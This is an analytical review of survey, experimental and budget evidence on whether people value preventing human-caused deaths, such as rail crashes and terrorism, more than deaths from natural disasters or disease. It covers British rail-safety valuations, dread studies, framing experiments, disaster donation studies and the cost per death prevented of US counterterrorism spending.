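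Later British research found no such premium for rail. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, give the results of two rounds of a survey that asked people to balance deaths in rail accidents and fires against deaths on the road. The first round took place in late 1998. The second followed in early 2000, a few months after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. The table shows the value of preventing each kind of death relative to a road death:

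| Cause of death | Late 1998 | Early 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rail accident | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fire in a public place | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fire at home | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Before the crash, respondents valued a rail death 17 percent less than a road death. After it, the two were equal. (Robinson and colleagues list this result the wrong way round, with rail and fire deaths worth up to 20 percent more than road deaths. They may have inverted the ratio, since 1 ÷ 0.83 is about 1.2.)

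Chilton and colleagues attribute the rise in the rail figure to the media coverage and political reaction that followed Ladbroke Grove. But the second round also deliberately included more regular rail users, who had more to gain from safer trains, so the crash may not explain the whole rise. Either way, the public's ratios stayed close to 1 when the official value for a rail death was more than twice that for a road death.

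### How baseline risk can hide dread

These results are puzzling, because people seem to fear dying in a train crash more than dying in a car. In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) tested one explanation, that people dread rail accidents but this may be offset by knowing they are very unlikely to die in one. In Britain the average yearly risk of death was then about 40 in 50 million by rail and 1,400 in 50 million by car.

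The researchers brought 157 people together in small groups and separated the two effects in three steps:

1. Participants learned the average yearly risk of several kinds of death and estimated their own risk of each.
2. In a blind round, they saw only the sizes of their risks, under labels such as "Accident C". They chose which of two risks they would rather see rise by a small amount, such as 10 in 50 million. The researchers then raised that increase until the participant found it as bad as the original increase in the other risk.
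3. They answered the same questions again, knowing what each accident was.

Suppose a woman's risk is 400 in 50 million for accident A and 10 in 50 million for accident B. In the blind round, she thinks adding 400 to the risk of B would be as bad as adding 10 to the risk of A. When she learns that B is a train crash, she will accept an increase of only 200 in its risk. Only her knowledge of the cause has changed, so her dread of B relative to A is 400 ÷ 200 = 2.

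The table gives the average dread of each cause relative to a pedestrian accident. Two groups of participants rated car accidents, so that row has two figures.

| Cause of death | Yearly risk per 50 million | Dread effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rail accident | 40 | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
| Accident at a hazardous plant | 250 | 1.53 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.45 |
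| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.40 and 1.67 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 |
| Accident at home | 2,000 | 0.81 |

Murder is missing because the researchers compared every other cause with it before converting the results to this scale. But they report that participants dreaded murder more than any other cause, so its dread effect must be above 8.65. (Robinson and colleagues list murder among the causes with effects between 0.8 and 1.9, which seems to be another slip.)

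Murder and accidents at hazardous plants both had an average risk of 250 in 50 million, and humans are behind both. Respondents dreaded murder more, which is some evidence that malice matters. Human causation in general seems to matter much less, since accidents at hazardous plants, the clearest industrial risk on the list, scored slightly below drowning, which often involves no one but the victim.

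The exact figures are unreliable. For rail accidents, a few extreme answers raised the ordinary average dread effect to 14,532. Removing the four highest and four lowest answers cut it to 185, and the median was only 3.1. The 8.65 in the table is a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so a few huge answers count for less. The ranking of the causes is more reliable than the size of the differences between them, since it broadly matched participants' separate ranking of the causes from most to least dreaded.

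Chilton and colleagues then estimated how much baseline risk and dread each contribute to the VSL, using earlier surveys for the values themselves:

VSL = £38.4 billion × baseline risk + £165,740 × dread effect

For a car accident, the baseline term is £38.4 billion × 1,400/50,000,000, or about £1.08 million. With the higher of the two dread effects, the dread term adds £165,740 × 1.67, or about £0.28 million, bringing the total to £1.35 million. For a rail accident, the baseline term is £0.03 million and the dread term is £1.43 million, which total £1.46 million. The totals are similar, although baseline risk makes up four-fifths of the car figure and dread makes up almost all of the rail figure.

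This fits the explanation, but the researchers offer the equation only as an illustration, and it fits other causes badly. It puts the value of preventing a death in a home fire at 0.4 times that of preventing a road death, while the survey of early 2000 found 0.89. For fires in public places, the equation gives about 1.5, while the survey found 0.96. Because the equation is based on only five data points, it supports the idea that low baseline risk can offset dread, but not any particular estimate of how much.

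There is also a question about whether baseline risk should count. If *p* is a person's larger risk and *q* the smaller one, Chilton and colleagues show that adding *x* to the larger risk is exactly as bad, in terms of survival, as adding *y* to the smaller one when

y = x × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)

If one risk of death is 400 in 50 million and another is 10 in 50 million, adding 10 to the larger risk raises the overall chance of dying as much as adding 10.00008 to the smaller. But 112 of the 157 participants tried to some degree to level the risks, in the extreme case accepting an extra 400 on the smaller risk before they switched to the extra 10 on the larger. In follow-up interviews, people spoke of "evening up" the numbers.

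If levelling is just a mistake about probability, a government has little reason to let it cancel out dread, and people's feelings would support a higher value for rail deaths than for road deaths. But it is legitimate to let levelling cancel out dread if it expresses a considered wish to tackle the biggest dangers first. Chilton and colleagues recommended in their report to the Health and Safety Executive that the road value be used for all the causes they had studied. That advice doesn't depend on the equation, because the direct comparisons had already given ratios close to 1.

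When a survey asks about deaths prevented across the whole country, baseline risk can also affect answers through self-interest. Someone who never takes the train gains nothing personally from preventing ten rail deaths but probably gains a little from preventing ten road deaths. Respondents may therefore put a lower value on preventing rail deaths only because most of them drive.

### Who is to blame

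The Health and Safety Executive also paid for a survey, reported by Chilton and colleagues, that asked people to choose as citizens rather than for their own safety. Respondents compared scenarios that differed in the number of deaths prevented (10, 15, 25 or 50), the age of the typical victim, the length and severity of any illness before death, and who was most to blame. The cause of death was hidden in one round and named in another, where the causes included rail accidents, car accidents, accidents at work and several cancers.

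Blame was one of the main influences on people's priorities, along with youth and long suffering. Respondents gave preventing rail deaths clear priority over preventing the deaths of car drivers, but the survey had described the drivers as mainly to blame for their own deaths and the rail passengers as blameless. The researchers' statistical model predicted that if someone else had been at fault in the car accidents, the value of preventing a rail death would have fallen to 1.16 times that of preventing a car driver's death.

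Most of the priority for rail therefore came from respondents giving less weight to victims who had caused their own deaths. Viscusi's point about moral hazard is similar, since people who build in the path of a hurricane may lose sympathy as careless drivers do. A premium for human-caused deaths would require people to pay more to prevent a death that someone else causes than one that nobody causes, and neither result shows this.

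Some of the follow-up interviews from the dread study address that question more directly. One participant, who worked with victims of crime, said that fire was probably the worst way she could imagine dying, but she would still rather protect the public from murder, because with a fire "there's not one person wanting to kill someone else". Another thought murder would be harder on the bereaved, who would always wonder why it had happened. Both were considering more than fear of their own death. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they do show that some people's answers contain a moral judgment that a measure of dread would miss.

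### Nuclear and chemical accidents

By far the largest ratio in the review by Robinson and colleagues comes from Itaoka and colleagues' survey of 1,513 people in Japan. Respondents valued preventing a death in a nuclear disaster 60 times as highly as preventing a death from the routine operation of fossil-fuel power plants. Humans build both kinds of plant, so the premium would have to be for avoiding catastrophe or radiation, rather than for avoiding human causes over natural ones.

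The ratio probably doesn't mean that respondents cared more about one kind of death than the other. Robinson and colleagues think respondents paid little attention to how unlikely a nuclear disaster was. A household that offered $30 for a nuclear safety programme preventing one death a year, and $30 for cleaner fossil-fuel plants preventing 60, would produce the same 60-to-1 ratio per death prevented even if it cared equally about both kinds of death.

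The evidence on chemical risks is less dramatic. Chilton and colleagues found only modest dread of accidents at hazardous plants, and their equation implies a VSL for such accidents of about £0.45 million, a third of the road value. That estimate has all the same problems as the equation. In the survey by Pike and colleagues, by contrast, deaths from environmental disasters were worth twice as much as pandemic deaths, but the category mixes oil spills, chemical leaks and a nuclear accident. These results give no usable multiplier for deaths from dangerous technology.

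### Accidents and disease in Sweden

*Value of Statistical Life and Cause of Accident* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell, 2010) used a Swedish mail survey of 5,000 people to compare traffic accidents, fires and drowning. Respondents said whether they would buy safety measures that differed in cost, type of accident, baseline risk and the size of the cut in risk. In the working-paper version, the estimated value of a statistical life was about a third lower for fire and drowning than for traffic. Respondents worried more about traffic, but the difference in worry was too small to explain the whole gap.

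Respondents valued a drowning death a third less than a traffic death, so one traffic death was worth about 1.5 drownings. This gap does not clearly show a premium on human-caused deaths, because the values for fire and drowning deaths were statistically indistinguishable, although people start many fires through carelessness or arson. If human causation raised the value of a death, the value for fire deaths should have been closer to the value for traffic deaths.

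Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2010), in *Preferences for lives, injuries, and age*, asked Swedes to choose between public projects that would prevent different numbers of deaths and serious injuries in fires or traffic accidents. The cause of death or injury made no significant difference to their choices. Age mattered far more, with one child's death counting for as much as the deaths of 1.4 adults aged 35 to 45 or 3.3 people aged 65 to 75. The same research team thus found that people valued traffic safety more when paying for themselves, but not when choosing for others. The choices about others seem the better guide for public spending.

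The premium reverses when human-caused deaths are compared with deaths from disease. Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues (2019), in *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, asked 500 Swedes aged 50 to 74 what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying from several causes. The VSL was 73 percent higher for sudden cardiac arrest than for a road accident, 92 to 113 percent higher for two cancers, and 118 percent higher for ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses its victims. Respondents therefore valued preventing a road death, which is human-caused, about half as much as preventing a death from cancer or ALS.

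Suffering may explain the figures for cancer and ALS, but not the one for cardiac arrest, which kills suddenly. The respondents' age may partly explain that figure, because people over 50 have good reason to think about their hearts. American results are mixed. Robinson and colleagues report that Van Houtven and colleagues found people valued preventing cancer deaths up to three times as much as preventing deaths in car crashes, while Magat and colleagues found no difference in value between preventing deaths in car crashes and deaths from lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

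### The ratios side by side

Each ratio in the table divides the value of preventing the first kind of death by the value of preventing the second.

| Survey | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-caused against mostly natural** | | |
| Viscusi, United States | Terrorism to natural disaster | almost 2 |
| Viscusi, United States | Traffic to natural disaster | about 2 |
| Pike and colleagues, United States | Terrorism to pandemic | nearly 1.5 |
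| Pike and colleagues, United States | Environmental disaster to pandemic | 2 |
| Carlsson and colleagues, Sweden, own money | Traffic to drowning | about 1.5 |
| Olofsson and colleagues, Sweden | Road accident to cardiac arrest | 0.58 |
| Olofsson and colleagues, Sweden | Road accident to cancer | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Olofsson and colleagues, Sweden | Road accident to ALS | 0.46 |
| **Human-caused or mixed causes** | | |
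| Viscusi, United States | Terrorism to traffic | about 1 |
| Chilton and colleagues, Britain | Rail to road, before and after Ladbroke Grove | 0.83 and 1.00 |
| Chilton and colleagues, Britain | Rail to car, driver not to blame | 1.16 |
| Carlsson and colleagues, Sweden, own money | Fire to traffic | about 0.67 |
| Carlsson and colleagues, Sweden, public projects | Fire to traffic | no significant difference |
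| Itaoka and colleagues, Japan | Nuclear disaster to fossil-fuel pollution | 60 |

These numbers don't fit a single premium for human causation. Road deaths are all human-caused, yet respondents valued preventing one about twice as much as preventing a death in a natural disaster and about half as much as preventing a death from cancer. Excluding the nuclear figure, the values vary more among natural causes than among human ones. Disasters and pandemics are rare and remote, and people may doubt that a policy can stop them, whereas most respondents probably know someone who has died of heart disease or cancer.

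Differences in method also make the results harder to compare. Olofsson and colleagues asked people about paying for their own safety, whereas Viscusi asked them to choose between public policies, as did Pike and colleagues. To reconcile the results, researchers would need to ask the same people about attacks, accidents, disasters and diseases in one survey, with the same reduction in risk, the same personal exposure and equally quick deaths. They could include two otherwise identical floods, one caused by rain alone and the other by the failure of a negligently built dam. If human causation matters in itself, people should pay more to prevent deaths from the dam failure. If people only discount remote disasters, they should pay the same to prevent deaths from either flood, and less than they would for deaths from traffic accidents.

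## Experiments that change only the cause of a harm

Terrorism and hurricanes differ in so many ways that a ratio between them cannot show how much the human cause matters. An experiment can come closer if researchers write two descriptions of the same injury or number of deaths that differ only in the stated cause, and randomly assign each person to read one. The two groups should be about equally fearful and equally exposed to the danger, so any sizeable difference between their average answers must come from the change in the text.

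Even so, changing only the stated cause can lead readers to assume other differences. Someone who reads that a factory leak killed the fish in a lake, rather than a natural bloom of algae, may also assume that the leak will happen again, that inspections could stop it, or that the factory will pay for the damage. The experiments below vary in how well they rule out such assumptions and in what participants do, from rating a harm to giving away their own money.

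### Dead birds and the affect heuristic

*Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how people judge harms that differ only in their cause. For example, people judged bird deaths from an oil spill as worse when humans had caused them than when nature had, even though the number of birds killed was the same.

Siegrist and Sütterlin explain this with the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something by the overall good or bad feeling it arouses. On this account, human-caused harms arouse worse feelings than natural ones, which makes the harms seem worse.

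Siegrist and Sütterlin tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which here estimates how much of the cause's effect on ratings runs through how bad people feel. Suppose people who read about a human cause rate the birds' deaths one point worse on average than people who read about a natural cause, but people who feel equally bad give equal ratings whichever version they read. The feeling then accounts for the whole difference. They found this pattern, which is called full mediation.

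They conclude that feelings bias people's decisions, and they warn that the public may reject cost-benefit analyses because these treat equal losses the same. But full mediation does not establish bias. Someone who believes that a shipping company wrongly cut corners will usually be angry about it, and her anger will predict her rating. The statistics would therefore look the same whether a moral judgment produced the anger or a gut feeling took the place of judgment. Ratings of how bad people feel and how bad they think something is may also measure nearly the same thing, in which case one would almost inevitably "explain" the other.

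A harsher rating for the human-caused version makes sense if respondents think they are rating the whole event, because that version may contain a wrong that the natural one lacks. If they think they are rating only the loss of the birds, the cause is irrelevant, because the same number died in both versions.

Another of their results is better evidence of bias. People given identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power judged nuclear power more negatively. Nobody had done anything wrong in either case, so an existing dislike of nuclear power seems to have affected how people interpreted the information. However, both technologies are human-made, so we can't tell from this result whether people place a premium on human causes over natural ones.

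### Lightning and power lines

People might stop treating human-caused and natural harms differently if they saw both versions and noticed that the harm was the same. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011) reports a test of this kind, in which 185 people, mostly undergraduates, compared ten pairs of misfortunes. In one pair, the victim suffers equally severe electrical burns from a nearby lightning strike or from stepping on a downed power line. In another, the same rash comes from poison ivy or formaldehyde. Participants said which version was scarier, more dangerous, more likely, more unfair and worse, and which they would prefer if one had to happen to them. Another 91 people judged the same pairs for outrage and for the responsibility of the victim and of any perpetrator.

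The table shows the number of pairs, out of ten, in which significantly more people chose the artificial version, and the number in which significantly more chose the natural one.

| Judgment | Artificial | Natural | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Scarier | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Worse | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| More unfair | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| More likely | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Perpetrator more responsible | 9 | 0 | 1 |
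| Victim more responsible | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| More outrageous | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Across the ten pairs, 97 of the 185 participants had a statistically significant preference for the natural versions, compared with about nine expected by chance. None had a significant preference for the artificial versions. The preference therefore persists when people compare the versions directly, at least among students.

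The preference for the natural versions does not look much like a moral judgment. Participants who strongly preferred them were no more likely than others to call the artificial ones unfair (the correlation was 0.02). Fear does not fully explain the preference either. The researchers estimated that someone who found both versions equally scary, dangerous and bad would still lean towards the natural one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Outrage might explain the rest, but the researchers measured it in a different group, so they could compare it with preferences only across the ten pairs. That is too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

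People may simply like nature. Rozin, Chen and colleagues report in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* that American adults tend to think natural products are better, and sometimes rate them above artificial products that are in fact superior. In *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, Siegrist and Berthold (2024) asked 531 Germans whether they agreed with statements such as "What comes from nature cannot be bad in principle." People who agreed more strongly saw greater risks from human-made hazards such as pesticides and genetically modified food. Agreement was more weakly linked to the perceived risks of natural hazards such as lightning.

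If this explains the preference, people are being lenient about natural harms rather than condemning anyone for human-caused ones. That would be a poor reason to spend less on a river wall than on station security, since admiring nature doesn't make floods less deadly.

Some of the pairs also differ in more than the cause. One compares cancer from a genetic defect with cancer from smoking, which many people would blame on the victim. Another compares a leg broken on a hike with one broken in a car crash. And a person can prefer lightning burns to power-line burns without thinking that the government should spend more on preventing power-line burns.

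### Paying to prevent damage

Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, came closer to measuring the premium. They asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment that were described as caused by either humans or nature. People offered significantly more when humans were the cause, "though the effect was not large". According to Shreedhar and Mourato (2020), in *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation*, people also found human-caused harm more upsetting, which is why Kahneman and his co-authors called the difference the "outrage effect".

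In a field experiment in the Netherlands, Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues also found that people said they would pay significantly more to correct environmental problems caused by humans than those with natural causes (*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP values*). The researchers found no support for a separate hypothesis about moral responsibility.

These offers are hard to convert into a value per death. In the 1993 study, the average offers for 16 issues closely followed simple ratings of how important each issue was, and Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people were expressing attitudes rather than stating economic values. (A grant from the oil company Chevron supported the research, and oil companies had an interest in whether courts would trust surveys that put a price on spills.)

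*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) illustrates the problem with a survey about birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Respondents said they would pay an average of $80 for nets to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have pictured one exhausted bird covered in oil and answered according to how they felt about it.

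Suppose that blaming a company for the deaths also raised the average offer by 10 percent, from $80 to $88. This could mean that people value each bird 10 percent more when a company is to blame. But saving a hundred times as many birds raised the offer by the same amount, so the increase could equally mean that the company's blame matters as much to people as saving another 198,000 birds. We can't tell from the offers which interpretation is right. The same problem arises with human lives. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade cite an experiment by Baron and Greene in which offers stayed the same when the number of lives saved was ten times larger.

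The same paper describes an experiment in which adults eligible for jury service judged companies whose products had injured people. They were just as outraged by mild harm as by severe harm, although they wanted heavier punishment for severe harm. If the premium expresses outrage, it may be a response to what someone did rather than to each death that followed.

A ratio is the wrong way to express the premium for human-caused deaths if the premium doesn't depend on how many people die. Suppose a person would pay $10 more to prevent a dam failure caused by negligence than one with a natural cause, whether the failure would kill ten people or a thousand. Her premium is $1 per death in the small disaster and one cent per death in the large one. An agency that doubled the value of preventing each human-caused death would greatly overstate her premium for the large disaster.

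It is also unclear whether the premium would persist when people compare different problems. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked 100 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing and about a rise in myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who saw the reef problem first rated its importance at 3.78, while people who saw the cancer problem first rated its importance at 3.24. Each group then rated the other problem with both in mind, and this time the cancer scored higher, at 4.26 compared with 3.62 for the reefs.

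The human-caused problem thus seemed more important than the other when people judged it alone, but less important when they compared the two. The problems differ in many ways besides their causes, so this isn't a test of the premium. But a government dividing up a budget has to compare problems, and most experiments on human and natural causes show each person only one version. The students who compared lightning with power lines saw both, but they weren't dividing up money.

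### Stories about the origin of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to vary the cause of a real disaster whose victims stayed the same. In June 2020, Shreedhar and Mourato assigned 1,081 people in the United Kingdom to read one of four articles:

- an unrelated article, for comparison
- an article tracing the virus to wild animals
- an article adding that human destruction of nature makes such outbreaks more likely
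- an article adding to all of this the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan

The article that blamed the destruction of nature significantly raised support for conservation policies, especially a ban on the commercial trade in wildlife. The effect was weaker when the article left out the human cause. It was also weaker when the article mentioned the laboratory, perhaps because readers could then blame scientists instead of a way of life they shared. Participants could also donate real money to nature conservation. Those who had read about the destruction of nature were more likely to give at least the suggested £10, but none of the articles changed the average donation.

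A human cause raised support for prevention here. But readers who learn that trade in wild animals spreads disease also have a new reason to think that a ban would save lives, and they may support it for that reason alone, without caring more about each death. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell every group that the policy would prevent the same number of deaths.

In May 2020, Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues gave some Americans news extracts about human error and misconduct in a Chinese laboratory, and others extracts about the natural origins of the COVID-19 virus (*Narratives and opinion polarization*, 2024). A control group read neither. The laboratory extracts raised the average estimated probability of a laboratory accident from 21 to 33 percent, but had no significant effect on average opinions about foreign trade, climate protection or science. The extracts about natural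 origins raised support for climate protection and trust in science.

This is weak evidence against a premium. Antinyan and colleagues did not ask about laboratory safety or pandemic prevention, the policies that a premium should affect. The treatment was also mild, since people who read the laboratory story still thought a natural origin was more likely. The averages also hide differences between states, because the laboratory story widened the gap in opinion between Republican- and Democratic-leaning states on climate change and trade. When a cause is politically charged, people may respond to what it implies about their opponents as much as to the deaths.

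### Giving to the victims of disasters

In four studies, *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011) found that people gave less to victims of human-caused disasters than to victims of natural ones. We might expect the reverse if people value a life more when humans threaten it.

The researchers first told 76 adults about a fictional island where dams had failed during a storm and people now faced famine. In one version, the dams were well built but the storm was unusually strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the money for building them. Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 when the storm was to blame and 4.55 when the officials were.

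This comparison of a natural flood with one caused by negligence is almost ideal, except that it concerns relief rather than prevention. It is also flawed because readers who learn that officials stole the money for the dams have reason to fear that officials will steal their donations too.

A second study found the same difference between the 2004 Asian tsunami and the war in Darfur, but those disasters differ in many ways besides their cause. The third study went back to a controlled comparison and used real money. In it, 115 students were told about a famine caused by either drought or armed conflict. Each student received £3 in coins for taking part and could put any of it in an envelope for the victims. On average they gave just over £2.

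Those who read about armed conflict blamed the victims more. People who blamed the victims more also thought the victims were doing less to help themselves, and those who thought this gave less. These two beliefs explained the whole effect of the cause, although the article had not suggested that the victims were at fault. Zagefka and colleagues suggest that people want to believe the world is just, so they look for reasons why victims deserve their suffering, and these are easier to find when humans caused the disaster. For example, people might suspect a starving family of having supported one side in a war, but they could not blame it for a drought.

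The last study held the human cause fixed and varied whether the victims were to blame. All 196 students read about African villagers whose homes rebel groups had destroyed. Students who learned that the villagers had stayed out of the conflict gave an average of £1.74 of their £3, while those who learned that the villagers had supported another militia gave £1.40. Respondents in the British survey similarly gave less priority to careless drivers. A human cause lowers donations partly because it makes people suspect that the victims are to blame.

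This may be why Siegrist and Sütterlin found the opposite effect with birds, which can't be blamed for an oil spill. Shreedhar and Mourato mention their earlier experiment in which people gave more to wildlife conservation after a film that traced the loss of wildlife to causes such as poaching than after one that left the causes out. The comparison is imperfect because the second film gave no cause, rather than a natural one, but it suggests that a human cause can raise donations when the victims are plainly innocent.

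### Preventing a harm and relieving its victims

Donors who give less after a human-caused disaster might still pay more to prevent one. A taxpayer might want the government to spend $10 million on inspections that would stop a chemical leak. If the leak happens anyway, she may object to spending $10 million of public money on the victims because she thinks the company should pay. She may still care about them as much as she would about earthquake victims. People will pay less to deal with human-caused damage when they hold someone else, such as a polluting firm, responsible for it, which Shreedhar and Mourato call the responsibility effect.

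Stopping the leak saves the victims and keeps the company from wronging them, whereas a donation afterwards cannot undo the wrong. Someone who cares about both the victims and the wrong would have an extra reason to pay for prevention but not for relief.

Paying for relief and paying for prevention are not entirely different, however. Participants in the Dutch experiment offered more to correct existing problems when humans had caused them. Blame can also reduce support for prevention. If people think that the inhabitants of a war zone brought the war on themselves, they may be as reluctant to pay to prevent the next war as to feed its survivors. The effect of a human cause probably depends on whom people blame. When a bomb goes off in a railway station, people will blame the attacker and few will blame the passengers, so the donation studies are a poor guide to what the public would pay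 to prevent such an attack.

These experiments also provide the least evidence about cases like bombings. Deliberate violence appears mainly in the donation studies, where the money went to victims after the harm. The studies of willingness to pay for prevention dealt largely with environmental damage, and none compared a deliberate attack with an accident that would kill the same number of people.

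## What governments spend and what safety rules imply

Public budgets fill two gaps in the experiments, since the money is real and a good deal of it goes on preventing deliberate attacks. Governments rarely say what they would pay to prevent one more death from terrorism or floods, but economists can try to infer it from what they spend:

cost per death prevented = yearly spending ÷ deaths the spending prevents in a year

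Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on river walls that prevent five drownings, and $100 million a year on station security that prevents five bombing deaths. That is $10 million per death prevented for the walls and $20 million for the security, a ratio of 2. This ratio reflects a premium for preventing human-caused deaths only if officials know roughly how many deaths each programme will prevent, care only about those deaths, and spend what the public wants. Real budgets seldom meet any of these conditions.

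### American counterterrorism

In *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, Mueller and Stewart estimate that the United States spends about $115 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism. They call this a low estimate because it excludes overseas military action and nearly $50 billion in opportunity costs, the value of what people give up because of the security measures.

Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The cost per life saved is $115 billion divided by the number of additional people who would have died without the spending, but nobody can observe that number. Dividing by six would be wrong, because those people died despite the spending.

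Mueller and Stewart use the 124 known Islamist plots between the 2001 attacks and the end of 2017 to estimate how many deaths counterterrorism spending prevents. Plotters carried out 27 in some form, killing people in ten, and the authorities stopped the other 97. Most of the people behind the foiled plots seem to have been naive and incompetent, so Mueller and Stewart think that without the arrests yearly deaths might have risen from six to 12, or perhaps 18. If so, the spending prevents between six and 12 deaths a year and costs roughly $10–19 billion for each. That is more than a thousand times the $7.5 million at which they value a life.

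Because the number of deaths prevented is so uncertain, they also ask a break-even question: how many attacks would the spending have to avert each year to be worth its cost? By their estimate, the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, cost about $5 billion in all. The spending would therefore have to avert 23 attacks of that size every year, or about two a month:

$115 billion ÷ $5 billion = 23

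The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people and cost about $0.5 billion, so the spending would have to prevent 230 similar attacks a year.

A premium for terrorism deaths would make little difference to this result. Deaths account for only $400 million of the $5 billion for London. If each death counted double, as the review for US Customs and Border Protection suggested it might, the total would rise to $5.4 billion and the break-even number would fall from 23 attacks to about 21. If the spending prevents only 12 deaths a year, the premium would have to be over a thousand to one to justify it. No survey has found anything close to that for terrorism, so something other than the value people place on each death must explain most of the budget.

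### What the death toll leaves out

Defenders of the spending object that the death toll is low because the spending works. Former Vice President Dick Cheney claimed in 2009 that security measures had saved "perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives". Mueller and Stewart reply that officials have never produced evidence of many secret foiled plots. The terrorism specialist Marc Sageman, who followed all the American plots while in the intelligence community, told them he had seen no significant plot that the government had foiled and kept secret. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that security deters many attackers, since someone who can't get into an airport can attack a shopping mall.

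They add that Britain spends about half as much as the United States in proportion to its size, yet has also lost about six people a year to terrorism since 2001. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain has about a fifth as many people. Its death rate is therefore about five times as high, which is what we would expect if the extra American spending did some good. (Geography might also explain it, as Mueller and Stewart point out that Europe has no Atlantic Ocean to keep attackers out.)

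A harder problem is that one enormous attack can outweigh decades of small ones. The attacks of 2001 killed 2,975 people, about as many as terrorism would kill in 500 years at six deaths a year. The value of the spending therefore depends mostly on whether it prevents another attack on that scale, and 16 years without one is too short a time to tell. Mueller and Stewart argue that tornado deaths also vary as much as twentyfold from year to year, yet nobody thinks tornadoes are impossible to analyse. But terrorism deaths are far more uneven. By Mueller and Stewart's own figures, terrorism killed 2,982 people in the United States in 2001 and only 117 in the next 15 years combined. Their stronger argument is that forecasts of nuclear terrorism have failed. In 2004, for example, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not.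 Still, we can infer little from that failure about whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

Preventing an attack also prevents damage to property, trade and travel. To find what the government pays for the lives alone, we have to subtract the value of this other damage before dividing:

net cost per death prevented = (yearly spending − other damage prevented) ÷ deaths prevented

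If the spending averts 23 London-size attacks a year, it prevents 1,196 deaths and about $105.8 billion in other damage. Subtracting that damage from the spending leaves $9.2 billion for the lives saved, or $7.7 million each, which is close to the standard value. The table repeats this calculation under other assumptions, using Mueller and Stewart's estimates of what each attack cost.

| Attacks averted | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death, ignoring other damage | Net cost per death |
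|---|---|---|---|
| Two like Boston each year | 6 | $19.2 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Four like Boston each year | 12 | $9.6 billion | $9.4 billion |
| One like 2001 every ten years | 298 | $387 million | $311 million |
| 23 like London each year | 1,196 | $96 million | $7.7 million |
| One like 2001 every two years | 1,488 | $77 million | $1.7 million |

The net cost ranges from $1.7 million to $19 billion, a factor of about 11,000. Someone who thinks the spending prevents an attack like those of 2001 every two years should conclude that the government undervalues terrorism deaths. But if it prevents one every ten years, which still assumes a serious threat, the net cost is about 40 times the standard value. The bottom rows also use high estimates of indirect damage, many of which Mueller and Stewart think should be considerably lower.

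Public confidence and political stability are harder to price. Critics of the comparison with bathtubs argue that terrorism undermines trust and openness in a way that household accidents do not. Mueller and Stewart respond with polls showing that 88 percent of Americans were satisfied with their safety from physical harm before the 2001 attacks, and that the share rose slightly afterwards. After more than $1 trillion in extra domestic security spending, many Americans still said they felt no safer from terrorism than before the attacks. The spending seems to have done little to reassure people, although they might have felt worse without it. The table also leaves out deaths caused indirectly by fear, such as the hundreds of Americans who died on the roads after the 2001 attacks because they drove to avoid flying.

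It is also doubtful that officials weighed any of this. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found no risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security good enough to support the department's decisions. Politicians fear being blamed for an attack, but they can usually avoid blame for overspending. The budget may therefore reflect what officials think voters would punish rather than how much voters are willing to pay.

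### Preventing natural disasters

Natural disasters killed about 630 Americans a year between 1999 and 2008, around a hundred times the recent toll from Islamist terrorism. Spending on disaster preparedness also has a much better return than spending on counterterrorism. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimate that $1 spent on preparing for disasters prevents about $15 of future damage. If counterterrorism averts four attacks a year the size of the Boston Marathon bombing, it prevents $2 billion of damage for $115 billion, or less than two cents per dollar. To match the return on disaster preparedness, counterterrorism would have to avert about seven attacks a year on the scale of September 11, 2001.

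The comparison is rough. The $15 measures damage, so it doesn't give a cost per death. It also describes the effect of a little more preparedness, whereas the counterterrorism figure is an average over a whole budget. The first few billion dollars of counterterrorism might be worth far more than that average and the last few billion far less. But the gap is so wide that the government could probably do more good by moving some of the money to preparedness.

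This could mean that Americans care less about victims of natural disasters or, as Healy and Malhotra suggest, that politicians have little electoral reason to prepare for disasters. They compared disaster spending with election results and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, report that the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

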